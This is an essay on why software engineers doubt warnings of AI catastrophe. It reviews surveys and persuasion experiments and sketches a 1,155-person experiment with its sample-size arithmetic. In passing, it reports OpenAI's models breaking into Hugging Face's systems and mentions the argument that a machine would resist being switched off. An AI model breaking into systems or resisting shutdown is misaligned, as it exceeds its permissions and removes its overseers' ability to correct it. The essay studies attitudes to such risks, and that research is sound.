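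Developers don't seem very sure of AI tools, since only 7% of Stack Overflow's respondents would rely on AI output for important decisions. There is no comparable figure for staff at AI labs, who might trust the tools even less.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite MacKenzie and conclude that their survey of AI researchers supports the related idea that "distance lends enchantment". They infer this mainly from the variety of researchers' hopes and fears. But variety doesn't show uncertainty, because each researcher could be certain of a different opinion. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked how much each person's job involved AI, which could serve as a rough measure of distance, but they don't compare answers by it in the published analysis.

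The opponents' end of the curve is also unclear. The people who signed the November statement against Anthropic all distrust the company, but they disagree about the risk of extinction and so doubt different claims about its technology.

The certainty trough also explains users' confidence best when they never hear the makers' doubts. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios, and some lab staff publicly agreed with it. If a developer has read those posts and still feels safe, something other than the trough must explain why they rejected the makers' doubts.

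## What would tell the explanations apart

A developer who has heard the labs' warnings and still doubts them may be drawing on engineering experience, discounting sales talk, defending a professional role or thinking of the wrong argument. All four reasons would lead to the same answer on a survey. Asking developers why they doubt the warnings helps only a little, because hardly anyone would say they were protecting their status. But each explanation predicts that different things would make the doubt grow or shrink.

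| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence from other groups | Evidence from software engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering knowledge | Doubt follows relevant expertise | Mixed | None |
| Engineering knowledge | Doubt shrinks when models show a new dangerous ability | Some, mostly from what forecasters say they would do | None |
| Distrust of AI companies | Doubt shrinks when an independent source makes the same claim | Weak and indirect | None |
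| Professional authority | Doubt grows when an outsider makes the claim | None | None |
| Professional authority | Doubt grows when something threatens engineers' status | One indirect correlation | None about catastrophe |
| Unfamiliarity | Doubt shrinks after someone explains the arguments | Mostly small shifts | None |

### Expertise and new abilities

If engineers doubt claims of catastrophic risk because of what they know, their doubts should vary with the kind of work they do. People who run live services should differ from web developers on whether anyone would stop a misbehaving system in time, but not on whether governments would cooperate in a crisis, because neither group knows much about that. If one group were less worried on every question, temperament would be a more likely cause than knowledge.

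Interviews with 35 developers of AI agents, reported in *The Perils of Agency* (2026), suggest that developers' knowledge of risks may be narrow. The interviewees were good at spotting risks tied to their own product's purpose but found wider harms to society harder to anticipate. Nine said the technology was too new for their organisations to have established practices, and hype made it harder to see what the risks were.

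A researcher testing this prediction would have to measure knowledge, and the method matters. In a Clearer Thinking survey of 403 American adults, Travis M.'s *Study Report* found that people's own ratings of how much they knew about AI did not predict how concerned they were. Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025) instead scored people's knowledge, and found that those who knew more about AI's current capabilities recognised the risks of advanced AI more readily. The institute campaigns on those risks, and neither survey was about engineers. A quiz on what current models can do would be better than asking engineers to rate their own knowledge, since most would probably rate it highly.

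The knowledge explanation also predicts that an engineer who thinks models are too weak to be dangerous will worry more after a convincing demonstration that they aren't. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious tried something like this on small groups of conservatives and liberals. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found the first script's warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. When the second script replaced those warnings with an account of OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face, people stopped treating catastrophic risks as implausible fearmongering.

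That result fits both the knowledge explanation and the distrust explanation, because Engagious removed the executives from the script at the same time as it added the real incident. It also rewrote other parts of the script and did not assign people to the two versions at random.

### The same warning from different people

To test whether engineers doubt these warnings because they distrust the people giving them, a researcher has to present the same warning from different speakers. No published experiment appears to have done this with engineers and a warning of AI catastrophe, but two have done something fairly similar with the general public.

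Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 American adults short texts about AI's effect on the environment, attributed to either a scientist or a news outlet. The content of the texts changed beliefs much more than the source did. On a scale from −100 to 100, beliefs fell by 28 points after a negative text attributed to a scientist and by 30 after one attributed to a news outlet. They rose by between 20 and 21 points after the positive texts, whichever source was given.

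This counts against the idea that people mostly judge the speaker. But neither a scientist nor a journalist sells AI, so the experiment didn't test the kind of distrust engineers feel towards AI companies. People may ignore small differences between messengers and still react strongly to one who profits from being believed.

A Chinese experiment did include AI companies as a source. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes how 635 adults each spent 40 seconds reading a mock social media post about a risk from AI. The post was attributed to scientists, a government, AI companies, traditional media, popular science influencers or an AI system. Participants then rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. Only about 106 people read the post from each source, so the experiment could have missed small or moderate differences.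 Chinese adults may also see AI companies differently than American programmers do.

Other studies varied the argument and the speaker together. In Field's experiment, for example, the experts found Stuart Russell's text the most convincing, but that might be because of Russell's reputation or because his text was the best of the four.

Appeals to authority can also backfire. In *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?*, AI Impacts describes an informal poll in which members of the American public gave their p(doom), read one argument and gave it again. Most arguments raised the average slightly. The one based on expert opinion did worst, below even a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. One reader pointed out that this was probably because the text gave the experts' estimate as about 5%, while participants had started at an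 average of 24%, so many of them had reason to lower their estimates. An experiment that varies the source of a warning should therefore leave numbers out of the warning.

A test of these explanations can't assume that people trust academics, or that everyone hears a company chief's warning as marketing. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans viewed AI scientists less favourably than climate scientists or scientists in general. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, university researchers were among the most trusted guides to AI safety, but one person in five trusted nobody. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), the head of a consulting firm says that some executives see company chiefs' warnings as genuine concern.

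### Threats to status

The authority explanation needs evidence that engineers doubt catastrophic risk more when their standing is threatened. The closest finding comes from a survey of workers in general. *What is Work For?* (2026) reports that people who work mainly for status worried more than others about losing their own jobs to AI and less about its wider effects on society. They may play down the technology's importance to protect themselves, as the authority explanation suggests, or they may simply care more about their own careers than about society. The survey's "wider effects" also did not refer to extinction.

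A better study would separate the threat that other people stop asking for engineers' judgment from the threat that a machine does the programming they used to do. *Identity Threats as a Reason for Resistance to Artificial Intelligence* (Jussupow, Spohrer and Heinzl, 2022) made the equivalent distinction for doctors and medical students, between threats to their recognition as experts and threats to their role as independent carers. The software workers interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* mostly described losing work that felt authentic to them, whereas the authority explanation is about losing recognition.

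Researchers could deliberately create a small threat to programmers' status, but it should not also give them information about what AI can do. If programmers read an article reporting that AI now writes most code, the threat to their status could increase their doubt about catastrophic risk, while the evidence that AI is powerful could reduce it. An article reporting that governments have stopped consulting programmers about AI would avoid this problem, because it would threaten their status without describing the technology's abilities.

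### Following the same people

Surveys that sample different people each year can miss many changes of mind. If 40% of developers doubt the risk in both years, perhaps nobody has changed their mind, or perhaps 20% have become doubtful and another 20% have stopped doubting. Only a *panel*, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can distinguish these cases. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that repeated questions may help to separate real changes of mind from noise, and to show who responds sensibly to new evidence.

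Some studies have surveyed the same AI specialists more than once. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) followed machine-learning researchers for about three years and found that their forecasts of human-level AI were stable. But it had only 49 answers to that question, too few to say much about how individuals' forecasts changed.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is larger, and *Introducing LEAP* says it will run for three years. The institute asked members how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. It compared answers from 264 experts and superforecasters in mid-2025 and again about nine months later. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These rises were small, but 15% of the participants raised their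 answers by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by more than one point.

Some people who watched the same nine months of rapid progress came to expect less from AI. The question was about impact rather than danger, and no panel appears to have followed ordinary software engineers' views of catastrophic risk. A panel in 2026 would have been very informative because it would have recorded their opinions before and after models broke into real systems, and before and after the labs' staff spoke out.

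### A general tendency to worry about AI

All four explanations assume that engineers' doubt is specific to catastrophe. A study that Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025 gives a reason to check this assumption. Its 403 participants rated their concern about 16 problems, from deepfakes and job losses to superintelligence, on a scale from 0 to 4. Every pair of concerns was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.48, so people who worried more than others about deepfakes also tended to worry more about superintelligence.

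Travis M. also ran a factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying tendencies behind many answers. One general level of concern accounted for about 50% of the variation. This is nearly the same finding as the correlations, since 16 answers that all correlated at 0.48 would give a leading factor that accounts for (1 + 15 × 0.48) / 16, or 51%, of the variation. Some of the pattern may come from how people fill in forms, because some people tend to choose high numbers whatever the question.

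The sample was the general public, and only ten participants called themselves experts on AI. Engineers may distinguish more sharply between AI's problems. But if they don't, an engineer who isn't worried about extinction may simply be relaxed about AI as a whole, and a researcher who asked only about extinction would look for a special cause that doesn't exist. Surveys could avoid this mistake by also asking about deepfakes and jobs. If engineers were less worried than other people about all three, a general attitude toward AI would explain it. The knowledge and authority explanations would gain support only if the gap were much wider for extinction.

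General attitudes could come from values that none of the four explanations covers. *What governs attitudes towards AI* drew on surveys of 3,524 American adults and 425 technology workers taking an online master's degree in computer science, and found that individualism, egalitarianism, aversion to risk and scepticism about technology were important influences on attitudes to using and governing AI. A researcher should measure these before showing anyone a warning.

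The Clearer Thinking study also included a small test of the unfamiliarity explanation. About half of the participants saw a longer description of each problem, and the one for superintelligence included the idea of instrumental convergence. Average concern across all 16 problems was only 0.14 points higher in this group, a difference that could be due to chance. It is hard to conclude much about engineers from this result, but it is consistent with the modest effects in most other studies of persuasion.

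### An experiment with 1,155 engineers

An experiment could test distrust and professional authority together. A random sample of software engineers would all read the same one-page warning that AI could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The named author would be the chief of an AI company for a third of them, an academic with no ties to the industry for another third, and a software engineer at an ordinary firm for the rest. Everyone would then say whether they agreed that the chance of such an outcome this century is at least 1 in 100. Asking about a specific probability avoids counting people as doubters merely because they think other problems are more urgent.

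Suppose 40% agree when the company chief is the author and 50% when the academic is. The number of people needed in each group to detect that gap is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.50 − 0.40)²

= 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01

= 384.2, so 385 people.

The 1.96 sets the *significance level* at 5%, so if the author made no difference, the study would have a 5% chance of wrongly finding one. The 0.84 sets the *power* at 80%, which is the chance of detecting a real ten-point gap. The terms in the second bracket measure how much yes-or-no answers vary by chance. Three groups of 385 people make 1,155 in total.

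The result would favour different explanations depending on which authors engineers believed. These patterns are invented for illustration:

| Company chief | Academic | Fellow engineer | What the pattern favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 50% | Distrust of AI companies |
| 40% | 40% | 50% | Professional authority |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | Knowledge or unfamiliarity |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | None of the four; engineers may think insiders know more |

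The second pattern could also mean that engineers trust another engineer's knowledge of software. Adding a warning about AI-designed pathogens would help separate these explanations. Programmers have no special knowledge of pathogens, so if engineers still preferred the programmer's word, they would more likely be defending their profession.

The third pattern would fit the knowledge and unfamiliarity explanations equally well. To separate them, the researcher could give half of each group a clear explanation of the risk arguments before the warning, and the other half an equally long text about something else. Without any extra participants, each half would have about 577 people, which gives a 93% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. If the explanation raised agreement, that would support unfamiliarity. If it changed nothing, especially among engineers who then passed a short test on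 the arguments, knowledge would look more likely, but so would a different standard of proof.

### Practical difficulties

A sample of 1,155 is only just big enough. Comparing all three pairs of groups at the 5% level gives about a 12% chance of at least one false alarm. Reducing that chance takes a stricter test, which needs 513 people per group, or 1,539 in all. A researcher who can't recruit that many should name one main comparison in advance. Halving the gap between groups roughly quadruples the sample needed, so detecting a difference between 45% and 50% would take about 1,560 people per group.

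Engineers are also hard to sample at random, since no complete list of them exists. If one adult in 100 were a software engineer, finding 1,155 engineers would mean screening about 115,500 randomly chosen adults. Starting from a list of employees or professional members would be cheaper, but many would ignore the invitation. At the 14% completion rate of AI Impacts' survey of researchers, 1,155 answers would take 8,250 invitations. Refusals would distort the estimate of how many engineers doubt the risk more than the comparison between authors, because each participant would still be shown a randomly chosen author.

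If the only company chief named were Amodei and the only academic Yoshua Bengio, a difference in responses might reflect what people think of those two men. Using several names of each kind would reduce this problem. The attributions should also be true, which requires company chiefs and academics who are willing to sign the same text. Some of both signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023.

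A simpler version could use that sentence as the warning. According to Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement in an earlier survey. Among the reasons given by people who disagreed, 23.4% were that AI would not cause extinction and 8.8% were that people would keep it under control, while others were that different threats were more pressing. Asking engineers for their reasons would show whether they doubted the same thing. But agreement with a sentence about priorities is weak evidence of how likely people think extinction is, so the longer warning is worth using.

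Finally, the researcher should ask participants how honest and knowledgeable they thought the author was. If they trusted the academic no more than the company chief, the first pattern could not appear, even if they strongly distrusted the industry.

### Several causes at once

The four explanations can all be true of engineers as a group, because different engineers may doubt for different reasons. They can also be true of one person, and one may lead to another. For example, an engineer who has watched demonstrations fail for years may come to distrust vendors, never read what their staff write about alignment, and so know AI risk only from films. That engineer's doubt would come from knowledge, distrust and unfamiliarity together.

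An experiment can also miss overlapping causes. An engineer might doubt a warning both because it comes from a company and because nobody has explained why a machine would resist being switched off. If either reason is enough alone, this engineer would change their mind only if the warning came from someone else and also gave a reason for the machine's resistance. A study that tried each remedy separately would find that neither worked and might wrongly reject both explanations for the doubt.

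Giving some people both remedies would solve this, but the study would have to be much larger. To detect a ten-point effect that appears only when people get both, a researcher would need about 770 people in each of four groups, or about 3,080 in all.

Even a large experiment would show only what changes engineers' answers on the day, not what first made them doubt, because a doubt that began as distrust of one company may have become a settled opinion that no new speaker can shift. The result also might not hold in another country or after the next major incident. Asking the same engineers again each year would help show whether it holds after an incident, provided that enough of them kept answering. If 30% dropped out every year, only 566 of the original 1,155 would remain after two years, and they might be the ones most interested in the subject.
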